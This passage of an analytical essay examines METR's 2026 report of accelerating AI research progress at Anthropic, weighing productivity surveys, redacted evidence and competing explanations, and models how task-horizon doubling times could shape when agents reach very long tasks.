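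Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two claims are partly compatible, because METR ruled out only the growth of training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. But if the economists are right, the 80% is too high, and more of the speed-up would end when spending stopped accelerating.

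### How much faster the researchers work

Direct evidence on productivity is mixed. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into answering and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait as long for an experiment to finish.

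METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work from output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as useful per line as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. Others at METR dispute the assumptions, and nobody else has checked the mathematics.

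As a rough outside comparison, researchers surveyed at OpenAI said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, the remaining 60% would match the full team's output without agents if the agents made each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). If the agents made each person 12 times as productive, the team could match that output after losing more than nine tenths of its people. The survey answers are also guesses, and headcount is a crude measure of output, but the answers fit a twofold gain much better than a twelvefold one.

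### The missing evidence

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the risks worse. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published far more detailed data about its own work. McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a description of methods but harder to apply to an estimate of how much each cause contributed, though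 outsiders can't tell how separable the two were.

The organizations involved have mixed incentives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But its safety policy requires further precautions if two years of progress occur in one, and in August it had said it did not believe it had reached that threshold. METR takes no payment for its work, although the companies it evaluates give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its staff disagreed about how to interpret the data.

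The doubling in speed has not appeared in published time horizons. METR's doubling times for the period before October 2025 are about three to four and a half months, depending on the window, so at twice the speed the horizon would double every month and a half to two months. The horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is a doubling every 3.4 months and no faster than before. These models come from two different companies, and Anthropic's fastest progress was in models it hadn't released, so the acceleration could still show up later.

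If it does, and spreads to other companies, the dates would be much earlier. With a doubling time of 1.8 months, task horizons would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to 10,000 hours in about 14 months, compared with 29 months at the present rate.

### Why growth might slow

Growth in AI capabilities depends on computing power, and companies cannot keep increasing their spending on it quickly forever. The earlier prediction of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 was based on this limit.

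Suppose the 3.6-month doubling time lasts until the end of 2027 and then returns to seven months. The horizon would grow from 16 hours in May 2026 to about 750 hours by then. The slowdown would mainly affect the dates for longer attacks. The 160-hour date would not change, and the 1,000-hour date would slip by less than two months. The 10,000-hour date would move from 33 to 46 months after May 2026, and the 64,000-hour date from 43 to 65 months.

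Ord, who proposed the constant-risk rule for agents' failures, also argues that if recent gains came mainly from letting models think longer and use more text during a task, someone has to pay for that extra computing power on every attempt, unlike gains from better training. In the Lyptus tests on cyber tasks, using five times as many tokens made the horizon only 3.4 times as long, so the cost of an attempt grew faster than the length of task it could handle. If Ord is right, growth in horizons should soon fall back towards its pace before 2024, but his critics dispute how much of the progress came from extra computing power during tasks.

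The use of AI agents is growing quickly. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day, about twice the September figure. Another year of 62% monthly growth would take the median to more than $780,000 a day. Falling prices could offset some of that increase, but growth in use will have to slow, and any improvement that depends on that growth will slow too.

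METR found no sign of serious obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, which counts against a slowdown in 2027. It has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the study. The finding also covers only a year. At the present rate, a task horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would grow to about 400 hours in that time, so the finding does not support the later dates.

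Naam argues for extrapolating from 80% success on real research tasks, where he finds slower growth, rather than from the benchmark trend. A task horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 11.9 times to reach 1,000 hours. If each doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would reach that length in spring 2030. If each took a year and a half, as OpenAI's success rates between March and October imply, it would take almost 18 years.

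The same success rates give a very different result for the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks, which starts at 2 hours 13 minutes and would reach 1,000 hours in mid-2030 if it doubled every five months. Real work would still reach that length more than two years after the benchmark would if the benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

### Why the data do not settle the shape

The meeting formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. A small change in that assumption has little effect at first and a very large one later. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, the wait for n doublings is:

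T = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The table uses D = 3.6 months for the first doubling and starts from 16 hours.

| Length of work | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 hours | 17 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| 10,000 hours | 22 months | 33 months | 51 months |
| 64,000 hours | 26 months | 43 months | 77 months |

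The slowest of these paths takes three times as long as the fastest to reach 64,000 hours. On the accelerating path, the doubling times add up to no more than 36 months, after which the formula gives an infinite horizon, so it must fail before then.

Present measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the three paths. After almost 11 months, the paths would put the horizon at 167, 128 and 108 hours. The highest value is about one and a half times the lowest, while the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom. Lee drew the same conclusion in April. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which was released two months before it, and he wrote that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

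Testing more models would help only if the tasks were long enough to distinguish between them. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 take people eight hours or more, and the latest models fail few of the tasks. The November tasks are longer, but most of their human completion times are estimates, and errors in those times alone could bend the curve upwards or downwards.

A future ceiling would be just as hard to detect. On an S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. With a ceiling of 1,600 hours, a 16-hour horizon would grow only 1% more slowly than on an exponential, and with a ceiling of 16,000 hours, 0.1% more slowly. No benchmark could detect either difference, yet with the lower ceiling agents would never reach 10,000 hours. The lack of any slowing in METR's data is a good reason to prefer an exponential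 fit within the measured range, but only weak evidence that the exponential will continue for the next nine doublings.

Forecasters' recent records don't favour one shape either. *AI 2027* predicted faster growth in horizons for 2025 than occurred, while Cotra's forecast for 2026 looked too slow within weeks. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows these trends, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given about a 4% chance to acceleration of the kind METR reported.
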